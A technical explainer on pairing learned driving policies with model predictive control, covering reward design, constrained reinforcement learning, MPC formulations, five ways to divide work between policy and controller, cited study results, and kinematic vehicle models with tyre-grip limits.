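# Pairing learned driving policies with model predictive control: motion forecasts and safety checks before an action is carried out

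## Learned driving policies, predictive controllers and why they are combined

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car in place of a person. It turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Engineers have usually split this work into layers, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes their classical order. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) deliver raw data, and a localisation layer matches the data to a map to locate the car. Perception detects other road users and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a trajectory for the ego vehicle (the car the system is driving), and control converts the trajectory into commands for the actuators.

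Two quite different techniques can fill the planning layer. A policy is a function, here a trained neural network, that maps the observed traffic situation to an action. Model predictive control (MPC) chooses controls by repeatedly optimising a forecast over a short future and applying only the first step. MPC can also be used in the control layer, to follow a trajectory that another component has chosen. The low-level controller sits beneath both and produces the steering, throttle and brake commands.

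A car can use a learned policy to propose actions and a predictive controller to check them. Mainstream software is moving towards this kind of split. Autoware's *Architecture design*, the documentation of an open-source driving stack, describes a version 2.0 in which generators make candidate trajectories and a selector checks them and picks one. In release 2.0.0 the selector does not run yet, and whoever launches the system chooses a single generator. Some manufacturers instead train one "end-to-end" network from camera images to steering and acceleration, first by imitating human drivers and then, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, by reinforcement learning. The car can still check that network's output before it reaches the actuators.

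### Reinforcement learning on a highway ramp

Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Take a car on an entrance ramp that has to join highway traffic, the task in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* by Lubars, Gupta and colleagues (2020). Setting it up as an RL problem means fixing the following:

- **State**, the input to the policy. Here it is 20 numbers: the ego vehicle's two coordinates, speed and acceleration, and then, for the two nearest cars ahead and the two nearest behind, the relative position, relative speed, acceleration and a flag for whether the car is there at all.
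- **Action**, the output. Here it is the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for the next 0.2 seconds.
- **Reward**, a score for each time step: $r(x,u) = w_1 s(x,u) - w_2 - w_3 u^2$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the jerk. The term $s$ is 1 for a successful merge and −1 for a crash. The constant $w_2$ charges for time and the last term charges for a rough ride. Lubars and colleagues set $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = w_3 = 0.02$.

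Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum of future rewards,

$$V_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r(x_k,u_k) \,\middle|\, x_0 = x\right], \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. The algorithm in this case, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), adds noise to the policy's actions and records what follows. A second network learns from those records to estimate the long-run reward of each action, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Nobody has to write down how other drivers behave, because the simulator supplies examples.

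### What a crash penalty can and cannot do

The $\mathbb{E}$ in that formula is an average, so faster merges can offset additional crashes. In the merging reward, a crash scores 20 points less than a success, while five seconds of delay, or 25 time steps, lowers the score by 0.5 points. Leaving aside discounting and jerk, a policy that merges five seconds sooner therefore scores higher even if it crashes up to 2.5 percentage points more often. The reward weights set this trade-off whether or not anyone intended it.

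*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows that a penalty large enough to make accidents very rare also makes the policy hard to train. Suppose a drive without an accident earns between −1 and 1, a drive with one earns $-r$, and accidents happen with probability $p$. Accidents then change the expected reward by $-pr$. If that term is negligible, training may favour reckless overtaking, because it succeeds more often than patient overtaking. Holding accidents down to probability $p$ requires $r \gg 1/p$, so for the paper's example of $p = 10^{-9}$ the penalty must be far above a billion. But the variance of the reward grows roughly as $pr^2$, which is then larger than $r$, and the algorithm must estimate how to improve the policy from samples of this reward. It would also need about a billion drives, on average, to encounter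 one accident. Penalties in actual use are far smaller. For example, *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026) scores a collision at −50 and an arrival at +20.

A cleaner approach takes safety out of the reward altogether. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, and a *constrained* Markov decision process adds a separate cost $c$ and a limit $d$. In the form that *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses for driving, the task is

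$$\max_\pi \; V_\pi(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_\pi(x) \le d, \qquad C_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_c^k \, c(x_k,u_k)\Big],$$

where $C_\pi$ adds up expected costs just as $V_\pi$ adds up expected rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma_c$ of its own. Let $c$ be 1 at a crash and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting. The left side of the constraint is then simply the probability of a crash per drive, and $d = 0.001$ permits one crash in a thousand. This is a real improvement, since the engineer now states a tolerable rate instead of guessing at an exchange rate between crashes and seconds.

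The constraint still applies only to an average, though. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers the same framework for chemical plants, states that the guarantees are statistical and that the formulation does not prohibit individual violations. For driving, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, judge the remaining probability of an unsafe state to be unacceptably high. Setting $d = 0$ would in principle rule out crashes, because costs cannot be negative. But a learning algorithm estimates the expected cost from a finite number of drives, so it cannot distinguish zero from one in a million. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which rejects reward shaping alone because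 it lacks formal guarantees, also keeps its cost threshold above zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard constraints belong outside the learned part. In their design, the policy outputs only "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label such as "give way" for each other car. A non-learned planner then finds the trajectory that best fits those desires among those that stay on the road and keep clear of the other cars' predicted positions. This applies the safety condition to every plan, but a car that departs from its predicted path can still be hit, so their claim that the design always ensures functional safety is too strong.

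### The MPC problem

MPC works on the same principle. At each time step the controller measures the current state $s$ and solves an optimisation problem, which Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, write essentially as

$$\min_{\substack{x_0,\dots,x_N \\ u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}} \; \bar V(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l(x_k,u_k)$$

subject to

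$$\begin{aligned}
x_0 &= s, \\
x_{k+1} &= f(x_k,u_k), && 0 \le k < N, \\
h(x_k,u_k) &\ge 0, && 1 \le k < N, \\
h_N(x_N) &\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The $x_k$ are forecast states and the $u_k$ are planned controls, such as acceleration and steering angle. The model $f$ gives the next state from the current state and control. The cost $l$ increases with whatever the designer wants to avoid, such as deviation from a desired speed or harsh steering, and $\bar V$ estimates the cost after the forecast ends. The prediction horizon $N$ is how far ahead the forecast extends. Rahmani and colleagues use 16 steps of 0.1 seconds, and Lubars and colleagues plan over five seconds. Each $h$ is a constraint that the forecast must satisfy at every step, such as staying on the road or keeping a gap.

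The solver returns a sequence of controls, but the car carries out only the first, $u_0$. At the next time step, the controller measures the state again and re-solves the problem with the horizon moved forward by one step. Repeating the optimisation lets the controller correct for small forecast errors.

Unlike a penalty in a reward, a constraint cannot be traded against gains in speed or comfort. Sometimes no permitted plan exists, for example because another car has pulled out too close, and the solver then has nothing to return. For this reason, Reiter and colleagues note, practical controllers often replace strict constraints with heavy penalties on violating them. If the penalties have a suitable form and a high enough weight, the result still satisfies the constraints whenever a permitted plan exists, and otherwise violates them as little as possible. The last condition, $h_N$, helps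 to keep the car out of situations where no permitted plan exists. It requires the forecast to end in a terminal safe set, a set of states in which a known simple controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. Under suitable assumptions this gives recursive feasibility, which means that if a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at every later step.

Using MPC does not by itself make a controller safe, because MPC enforces only the constraints written into its optimisation problem. The controller that Rahmani and colleagues tested has limits on acceleration and steering but no hard constraint against collisions. It only lowers its target speed when the estimated time to a collision falls below a threshold. At a simulated intersection it crashed in 23.1% of 3,000 runs, against 24.7% for a network trained end to end with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm. The difference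 was not statistically significant. The test was deliberately harsh, with other cars that made no attempt to avoid a crash and some crashes that no driver could have avoided, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary roads.

### Where each method is weak

Reiter and colleagues compare MPC and RL property by property, and the weaknesses of one are mostly strengths of the other. MPC handles constraints inherently, which is hard to achieve in RL, where policies trained for safety tend to be either too conservative or prone to violating constraints. MPC's guarantee, however, holds only relative to its model.

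A learned policy needs far less computing time in the car than MPC. It takes one pass through a network, and engineers can put a tight upper limit on how long that takes. A solver for a nonlinear MPC problem often has no such limit, and outside special classes of problem it isn't guaranteed to find a plan that satisfies the constraints, let alone the best one. In the intersection experiment, a decision took 0.71 milliseconds for PPO and 38.04 for MPC, both well within the 100 available. However, RL needs computing time beforehand for training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which simulates a drifting car, a policy with an MPC-based check on its actions ran 3.6 times faster on average than an MPC planner, after more than 19 hours of training.

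MPC needs a model while the car is driving, and the usual solvers need one that is smooth enough to differentiate. RL usually needs a model too, but only as a training simulator, which can be slow and complicated. In the practical comparisons that Reiter and colleagues collected, from power systems to drone racing, MPC mostly did better where the model was known, though sometimes by less than 4% in cost. Some studies reported that RL did better where the model was poor, but they had not tried the versions of MPC designed to handle model error.

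An RL policy's behaviour outside its training data is hard to predict, while an MPC controller can be applied to any situation its model still describes. Rahmani and colleagues moved their controllers from the intersection to a highway merge without retraining. PPO left the road in all 3,000 runs. MPC succeeded in all runs in light and moderate traffic and in 87.8% in dense traffic. PPO failed partly because it had learned to output direct control commands for one road layout. A policy that had learned only to recommend a speed to the MPC controller never left the road and succeeded in 83.3% of the dense-traffic runs.

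### The 2020 merging study

Lubars and colleagues had compared the two methods on ramp merging six years earlier. In their hardest traffic, the highway cars drive at 7 metres per second with gaps of 3.4 to 9 metres, so another driver generally has to brake to let the ego vehicle in. Their MPC planner searches a grid of future times and distances for the best collision-free speed profile, but its forecasts ignore how the other cars will react to its plan. The DDPG policy had learned from experience to account for other cars making room.

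They also built a combined version. At each step, it runs the policy forward through the planner's prediction model to forecast a trajectory. The planner takes over if the forecast brings the ego vehicle too close to another car, if the planner can find no safe way to continue from the forecast's end, or if its own plan is both smoother and faster. Otherwise the policy's action is carried out unchanged. The distance threshold was 5.1 metres for cars 5 metres long, which leaves a margin of ten centimetres.

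Each test ran for 4,000 episodes. The table gives a selection of the results, in the order policy / MPC / combined.

| Traffic in training → in test | Crash rate (%) | Time to merge (s) | Mean absolute jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy → heavy | 0.225 / 0 / 0 | 25.00 / 29.84 / 28.79 | 0.352 / 1.105 / 0.780 |
| Medium → medium | 0.8 / 0 / 0 | 22.13 / 28.64 / 26.56 | 0.428 / 1.262 / 0.686 |
| Medium → heavy | 21.2 / 0 / 0.175 | 23.29 / 29.84 / 24.70 | 0.479 / 1.105 / 1.128 |
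| 11 m/s → 7 m/s | 85.1 / 0 / 0 | 23.81 / 29.84 / 24.40 | 0.838 / 1.105 / 1.196 |
| 11 m/s → 15 m/s | 18.8 / 0 / 0 | 15.29 / 14.48 / 15.48 | 0.558 / 1.153 / 0.651 |

In traffic like that used in its training, the policy was much smoother and merged sooner, and it crashed between 9 and 32 times in 4,000. In other traffic, its crash rate ranged from 1% to 85%. The combination prevented nearly all of those crashes and kept part of the time savings, but its ride was rougher than that of MPC alone in two of the four unfamiliar cases.

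Zero crashes in 4,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,300. Lubars and colleagues also chose their MPC settings by searching over hundreds, with a perfect merge record as one of the criteria. Every controller received the exact position, speed and acceleration of all cars within 125 metres. The combined version still crashed 7 times in one unfamiliar setting and twice in another, even though it checked every action. They say the check would in theory prevent all crashes if the prediction model were perfect, but their model was imperfect.

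### From proposal to pedal

Their algorithm already contains most of the sequence by which a learned policy and a predictive controller can share a car:

1. **Propose.** The policy maps the current situation to a proposed action, such as "change lane left" or a value for acceleration.
2. **Forecast.** A model carries the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic forward over the prediction horizon, on the assumption that the car acts as proposed.
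3. **Check.** A safety layer, meaning any component between policy and vehicle that can change an action, tests the forecast against the constraints.
4. **Pass on or replace.** An action that passes goes through as it is. One that fails gives way to another that the layer can accept. Either way the result is a verified action, verified under that layer's own model and assumptions.
5. **Carry out.** The low-level controller turns the verified action into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again from a fresh measurement.

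The last step was trivial in the ramp simulation because the simulator computed each car's next position directly from its speed. In a real car, the tyres, delays and the road surface all affect how the car responds to a command.

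## Ways to divide the work between policy and controller

A learned policy can propose actions for a predictive controller to check, but there are other ways to divide the work. They differ in what the policy outputs, which can range from a coarse decision such as "give way" to a specific steering angle, and in whether any other component can reject that output.

Reiter and colleagues sort combinations of RL and MPC by the role the MPC plays. It can be a teacher whose driving a network learns to imitate, or a critic that scores the network's actions during training. In either role, the finished car may have no MPC. In the third role, the MPC is part of the deployed system, as it is in all five arrangements below. They divide this third group further, partly by how the network and the optimiser are connected. In a *hierarchical* design, the network runs first and its output becomes an input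 to the optimisation problem, such as a reference or a constraint. In a *parallel* design, the two run side by side and the network's output corrects the optimiser's. In *postprocessing*, an MPC that was not used in training processes the output of a trained policy.

| Arrangement | The policy hands over | The controller | Classification | Veto over the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manoeuvre | "Go first", "give way" | plans a trajectory for that manoeuvre | Hierarchical | Only if the car has an alternative when no plan exists |
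| (b) Reference | A target state or a trajectory | plans close to it, or starts its search there | Hierarchical or postprocessing | Only through collision constraints in the controller |
| (c) Weights | The weights of the MPC cost | plans with those weights | Hierarchical | Only through constraints the policy cannot alter |
| (d) Blend | A steering command | computes its own command, and the car applies an average | Parallel | None |
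| (e) Check | A proposed action | accepts, changes or replaces it | Postprocessing | Yes |

A design's class does not determine its entry in the last column. Two hierarchical designs can connect the policy to the controller in the same way even though only one of them has a constraint against hitting other cars.

### (a) The policy picks a manoeuvre

Tram, Batkovic and colleagues (2019), in *Learning When to Drive in Intersections*, simulated a car on a fixed route through one or two crossings, with up to four other cars whose drivers might insist, yield or merely slow down. Suppose the forecast puts another car in the crossing at step $k$. The ego vehicle's position $p_k$ along its route must then be past the crossing point or short of it, by a margin $\Delta$:

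$$p_k \ge p^{\text{cross}} + \Delta \quad \text{or} \quad p_k \le p^{\text{cross}} - \Delta.$$

The "or" makes the problem harder for an optimiser because it splits the permitted positions into two separate regions for each car, so four cars can give up to 16 combinations. Tram and colleagues left this choice to the policy, which has six actions: take way, give way, or follow one of the four cars. Each action selects one side of every "or". The MPC then has the easy problem of planning a smooth speed profile over the next 3.3 seconds, assuming the other cars hold their speed.

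The policy sometimes selects an impossible side. If it decides to go first and the car cannot get across in time, the MPC has no solution. Tram and colleagues penalized this during training so that the policy learns to avoid such choices, but they describe no rule for overruling the choice on the road. Such a rule looks easy to add because their learning algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward of every action, so the car could take the highest-ranked action for which a plan exists.

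The baseline was the group's earlier system, which put the same kind of policy on top of a sliding-mode controller, a feedback law that maintains distance from one target car and does not plan ahead. An episode counted as a success if the car got through within 25 seconds without a collision. The MPC version succeeded in 97.3% of episodes at single crossings, compared with 96.1% for the baseline, and in 95.2% at double crossings, compared with 90.9%. On the single crossing, it also needed only about 10,000 training episodes, while the baseline needed 40,000. If each rate is based on the 300 test episodes the paper mentions, the single-crossing difference is about four episodes. The larger gain at double crossings makes sense because the MPC can consider several cars at once.

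Tram and colleagues report collisions only as a "collision to timeout ratio", which was 76% for the MPC version at double crossings. Depending on how one reads that ratio, between 2% and 4% of those episodes ended in a collision. They wrote that a complete system would add a separate safety layer (arrangement (e)), so that such a failure in arrangement (a) would trigger an intervention instead of a crash.

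Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios*, built something between (a) and (b). Once a second, their policy chooses one of nine planners that differ only in reference speed, from 0 to 9 metres per second. They tested it among recorded traffic, 100 episodes on each of two maps:

| | Intersection: collided / finished in 50 s | Roundabout: collided / finished in 50 s |
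|---|---|---|
| Policy choosing a planner | 10% / 85% | 8% / 91% |
| Always 3 m/s | 7% / 24% | 5% / 17% |
| Always 9 m/s | 59% / 9% | 47% / 22% |
| Random choice | 36% / 17% | 32% / 28% |

The policy clearly learned when to hurry. Li and colleagues also say that the low-level planners it chooses among guarantee safety, but collision rates of 8% and 10% contradict that, though some of the collisions may have happened because recorded cars cannot brake for the ego vehicle.

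### (b) The policy supplies a reference

A reference trajectory from the policy can help an MPC find a better plan. Planners that must run in real time often replace the full problem with a simpler one that is accurate only near some starting trajectory, usually the plan from the previous step. If that plan stayed behind a lorry, the next one probably will too, even where overtaking would be better. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (presented in 2023, posted online in December 2025) gets its starting trajectory from a policy instead. At each step, the policy drives a simulated copy of the scene over the prediction horizon, and the MPC solves a problem simplified around the resulting trajectory. The MPC doesn't have to follow that trajectory, and it falls back on its own previous plan if the simulation fails.

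The test ran each method for 1,000 episodes on a simulated three-lane highway with a target speed of 25 metres per second. An episode failed if the car hit something or left the road.

| | Light traffic: failed / mean speed | Dense traffic: failed / mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30.8% / 23.1 m/s | 54.0% / 22.5 m/s |
| MPC alone | 62.5% / 24.4 m/s | 78.8% / 24.8 m/s |
| Combined | 21.5% / 24.6 m/s | 35.3% / 24.5 m/s |

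The combination was safer than either of its parts. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026), a review, credits this approach with "improved adaptability and safety". "Improved" is fair, but the car still failed in more than a fifth of the episodes in light traffic. The baseline MPC was also weak, failing in 62.5% of them, so these results are little evidence of what a learned reference would add to a good planner. The Karlsruhe group also did not measure computing time, which increases because the method runs a simulation at every step.

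*Learning the References of Online Model Predictive Control for Urban Self-Driving* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) removes the collision constraints that *SRMPC* kept in softened form. Its policy reads the car's own state and 73 lidar distance measurements, and outputs eight numbers: a target position (two coordinates), heading and speed, and a weight for each. The MPC steers the car towards that target over a five-second horizon, subject to a vehicle model and limits on speed, acceleration and steering. It receives no information about other traffic, so avoiding collisions depends on the policy choosing a safe target.

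Each method was tested in 100 trials on a three-lane ring road in CARLA, a driving simulator, with six other cars. Both conventional MPC baselines received the true positions of those cars and assumed each would keep its speed and heading.

| | Success | Collision | Timeout | Mean speed (m/s) | Solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reference + MPC | 90% | 10% | 0% | 8.36 | 0.038 |
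| Policy alone | 74% | 26% | 0% | 8.25 | – |
| MPC, hard collision constraints | 64% | 24% | 12% | 5.32 | 0.132 |
| MPC, collision penalties | 75% | 25% | 0% | 5.97 | 0.076 |

The method's success rate fell from 90% to 75% when its inputs contained random errors of up to 10%, and no later step could catch a misplaced target.

### Tracking a plan is not checking it

Stripped down, an MPC that only tracks the policy's choice solves

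$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_k \|x_k - x^{\text{ref}}\|_Q^2 + \|u_k\|_R^2 + \|u_k - u_{k-1}\|_S^2$$

subject to the vehicle model and the limits on the controls. Here $\|z\|_Q^2$ is a sum of squares weighted by $Q$. The second and third terms discourage large and abrupt controls, so the ride is smoother than the policy's raw output, and the limits ensure that the plan never asks for more steering or braking than the car has. But the positions of other cars appear nowhere in the problem. Its solution is the same whether the lane ahead is empty or full.

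A tracking controller can cause a collision even when the policy's reference is safe. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the policy places a stopping point 10 metres ahead, just behind a parked van. With braking limited to 8 metres per second squared, the car needs $15^2/(2 \cdot 8) \approx 14$ metres to stop. The controller will brake as hard as its limits and cost allow, but its trajectory will still run at least four metres past the stopping point and into the van. The solver will report success because its constraints don't include avoiding the van. A collision check therefore has to examine the trajectory the controller will carry out, not only the policy's reference.

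### Hard constraints and penalties

When the optimization problem includes other cars, engineers must decide how strictly to enforce the constraints that keep the vehicle away from them. They can soften a hard constraint $h(x) \ge 0$ by replacing it with $h(x) + s \ge 0$, where the slack $s \ge 0$ is the size of the violation, and adding a penalty on $s$ to the objective.

Suppose a car must not go past position 0, but its cost $(p-2)^2$ is lowest two metres beyond that limit. A hard constraint gives $p = 0$. A quadratic penalty $\rho s^2$, where $s$ is the distance past the limit, gives $p = 2/(1+\rho)$, so with $\rho = 100$ the car ends up about two centimetres over. Raising $\rho$ shrinks the violation but never removes it. A linear penalty $\rho s$ gives exactly $p = 0$ once $\rho$ reaches 4, the rate at which the original cost falls at the limit, because the penalty then rises at least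 as fast as that cost falls. Control engineers call such a penalty exact.

Even an exact penalty differs from a hard constraint when no safe plan exists. With a hard constraint, the solver returns no plan, which clearly signals that the policy's choice has failed, and the car can switch to a backup plan. If the constraint is soft, the solver may return a plan that includes a gentle collision, in the same format as any other plan, so extra code has to check the slack and raise an alarm when it is positive. *SRMPC* softens its collision constraints in this way to ensure that a solution always exists, but it describes no such alarm. In the study by Li and colleagues, the planners place a very large penalty on dangerous positions, yet the group reports that the planners will give up safety to get past an obstacle when the reference speed is high.

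In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the MPC with hard constraints collided about as often as the one with penalties. They attribute this to the solver, which took 0.132 seconds on average when the controller was supposed to act every 0.1 seconds, so its commands arrived late. To treat all methods alike, they had also turned off the usual practice of starting each search from the previous solution, which probably made the delay worse. The timeouts (12%) came from another weakness of hard constraints. Once the car was slightly off the road, every plan began with a violation, so none was permitted and the car got stuck. Hard constraints are worth using only if the solver is fast enough and there is a fallback for when it finds no plan.

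### (c) The policy tunes the weights

The best balance between the competing aims in an MPC cost depends on the situation, so a policy can adjust the weights while the car drives. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) describes the usual form of this approach, in which the vehicle model and the constraints stay fixed.

Having the policy choose the weights looks like the safest way to involve it, since no choice of weights can make a forbidden plan permitted. But the weights still decide which permitted plan the car follows, and a plan that enters a bend too fast can leave the car with no permitted plan a second later. The weights can also make other goals outweigh a penalty. In the toy example, multiplying the pull towards the far point by 50 raises the threshold for an exact penalty from 4 to 200, so a penalty of 100 no longer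 keeps the car behind the line.

Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, reduced this risk by letting the policy choose only among weight sets found before any RL. They searched for sets that worked well for a full-size car following a racing line, scoring each on its largest sideways error and its typical speed error. They kept 26 sets that respected the MPC's limits and a maximum sideways error over a whole run. Some suited straights, some suited bends and a few suited both. The policy looks at the upcoming track and picks a set at fixed intervals. Even an untrained policy, which picks more or less arbitrarily, drove acceptably, and the trained policy did better than any single set.

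Zarrouki and colleagues conclude that the untrained policy guarantees safe performance, but their tests don't establish a guarantee. They checked each set only on its own, and switching between controllers that are each stable can still make the car unstable. Each set also includes the penalties for breaking soft constraints. "Safe" here means staying close to a racing line on an otherwise empty track, so the result doesn't carry over to traffic without further argument.

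Some designs also let the policy tune the safety margin. In *SRL-MPC* (2026), a method for mobile robots, the policy sets two cost weights and the distance to keep from nearby robots, while the MPC handles collision avoidance. The MPC can then enforce only the margin that the policy sets. A fixed lower limit on that distance would restore a constraint that the policy cannot override.

### (d) The car applies a blend of both commands

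Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, averages two steering angles:

$$\delta = \operatorname{sat}\big((1-\alpha)\,\delta_{\text{MPC}} + \alpha\,\delta_{\text{policy}}\big),$$

where "sat" cuts the result off at the steering limit of 0.4 radians. Soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm that rewards some randomness in order to keep exploring, trained the policy. The task was to bring a simulated car at 15 metres per second back to its path from an offset of 20 centimetres and a small heading error. The simulation has no other traffic and uses a simplified vehicle model that leaves out the limits of tyre grip.

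The root mean square sideways error over 20 seconds was 3.2 centimetres for a PID controller, the standard simple feedback law, 2.8 for MPC, 1.67 for the policy and 1.71 for the blend. Tatari then started the car from 25 combinations of offset and heading, with five separately trained policies, for 125 runs per controller. PID and MPC recovered every time. The policy lost the path in three runs, all from the extreme corners of its training range, and the blend lost it in the same three.

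The reason is that $\alpha$ is about 0.92, so the MPC can contribute at most $0.08 \times 0.4 \approx 0.03$ radians of steering, far too little to offset a policy that is steering fully the wrong way. Tatari had chosen $\alpha$ by performance on the ordinary task, where giving the policy more weight always improved the score, so the tuning left the MPC with little influence. Equal weights would have worsened performance only a little: at $\alpha = 0.5$ the error was 2.0 centimetres, still well below that of MPC alone. But with equal weights, the MPC can only cancel the policy's full steering in the wrong direction. To turn the car back, it needs more than half the weight. Tatari proposes lowering $\alpha$ whenever sensors or radio messages indicate unfamiliar conditions, which makes safety depend on detecting those conditions in time.

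A more serious problem with averaging in traffic is that the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the MPC would pass it on the right, both actions are safe, but their average drives the car straight into the obstacle. Reiter and colleagues note that, in parallel designs generally, altering the MPC's action can make it unsafe. Tatari acknowledges most of this and lists two guarantees, that the blend stays within the steering limit and that the MPC contributes something at every step. The blend does not enforce the MPC's limit on how fast the steering may change.

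### (e) The controller checks the policy's action

In the fifth arrangement, used in the 2020 ramp-merging system, the policy proposes an action and a safety layer checks it. This layer can be a shield, which accepts the action or replaces it with another from a fixed list, or a predictive safety filter, which uses MPC to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

Running an MPC after the policy is not enough to make it a safety filter. It also needs constraints on where the car will be and a backup plan for when the policy's proposed action fails to meet them. Tatari proposes a "true" predictive safety filter as the next step after blending, but its formula limits only the steering angle and its rate of change. The MPC in that formula penalises departures from the policy's steering angle, so it would still trade off that angle against its own objective, and it could not reject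 an action for leaving the road.

Reiter and colleagues question whether pairing a learned policy with a safety-checking MPC is the best use of effort, since anyone with an MPC good enough to guarantee safety could tune it directly with RL and drop the separate policy. That may well be right for racing or chemical plants. In a car, a separate check has the practical advantage that engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the safety argument, as long as that argument doesn't depend on the network's behavior.

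## Forecasting the car's own motion and carrying the forecast out

A safety layer checks a forecast of where the car will go, but an action such as "change lane left" contains no positions or steering angles, so it first has to be converted into a predicted path. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use simple rules to convert their policy's five actions: left, right, accelerate, decelerate and idle. Accelerating or decelerating moves the reference speed $v_r$ a fixed amount away from the current speed, and the other actions leave it unchanged. Going left or right makes the centre line of the neighbouring lane the reference line. A reference point then moves along the reference line by $v_r \Delta t$ in every time step of length $\Delta t$.

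In a lane change, those points jump a whole lane sideways at once, so they are not yet a forecast. An MPC therefore computes the steering and acceleration over ten steps that follow the points as closely as its vehicle model allows. The model's positions over those steps are the predicted path.

The forecast can use a policy's steering and acceleration outputs directly, but they cover only the first step. For the remaining steps, the safety layer can hold those controls constant, run the policy again at each forecast state (as Lubars and colleagues did), or let an optimiser choose the controls. The choice can change the result of the check. For example, holding a lane-change steering angle for three seconds may take the car off the road, even if the policy would have straightened the wheels after one second.

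### The kinematic bicycle model

The simplest common vehicle model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. In 2015, Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, used the standard equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot x &= v\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot y = v\sin(\psi+\beta), \\
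\dot\psi &= \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta, \qquad\quad\;\; \dot v = a, \\
\beta &= \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The car's centre of mass is at $(x,y)$, the car points in direction $\psi$, and its speed is $v$. The controls are the acceleration $a$ and the front wheels' steering angle $\delta$. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$. The slip angle $\beta$ is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves. A dot means rate of change, so $\dot\psi$ is the yaw rate.

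Take a car at 20 metres per second with both axles 1.4 metres from the centre of mass, and turn the front wheels 0.02 radians (about one degree) to the left:

- The slip angle is $\arctan(0.5 \tan 0.02) \approx 0.01$ radians.
- The yaw rate is $(20/1.4)\sin 0.01 \approx 0.14$ radians per second.
- The lateral acceleration is speed times yaw rate, about 2.9 m/s².
- The car follows a circle with a radius of 140 metres, and after one second it has moved about 1.6 metres to the left, nearly half a lane.

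In their merging paper, Li and colleagues print the yaw-rate equation with the whole wheelbase, $l_f+l_r$, in place of $l_r$, which would halve the yaw rate in this example. This may only be a misprint, but anyone reusing the equations should correct it.

### When the tyres cannot deliver the forecast

These equations do not limit how hard the car can turn. In reality, the force between tyre and surface cannot exceed the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the load on the tyre, so on a flat road the car's acceleration in any direction cannot exceed about $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². Dry asphalt has a $\mu$ of around 1, so a turn at 2.9 m/s² is well within the limit.

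On ice with $\mu = 0.2$, the tyres can supply only about 2 m/s² of acceleration. The kinematic model still forecasts a turn with a radius of 140 metres, but the tightest radius the car can achieve is about 204 metres. After two seconds, the forecast places the car 6.1 metres to the left, although it can have moved at most 3.9 metres. Braking further reduces the force available for turning because both draw on the same limited tyre force. If the car is already using 1.5 m/s² to turn, only $\sqrt{1.96^2-1.5^2} \approx 1.3$ m/s² remains for slowing down.

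Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, keep the simple model but restrict where a planner may use it. Earlier simulations had led the group to a rule that lateral acceleration should stay below $0.5\mu g$. They convert this into a steering limit that tightens with speed $V$:

$$\delta_{\max}(V) = \arctan\!\left[\left(\frac{l_f}{l_r}+1\right)\tan\!\left(\arcsin\frac{0.5\,\mu g\, l_r}{V^2}\right)\right].$$

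For the example car at 20 metres per second, the limit is 0.034 radians on a dry road and 0.007 on the ice. The steering angle of 0.02 radians correctly passes the check on the dry road and fails it on the ice.

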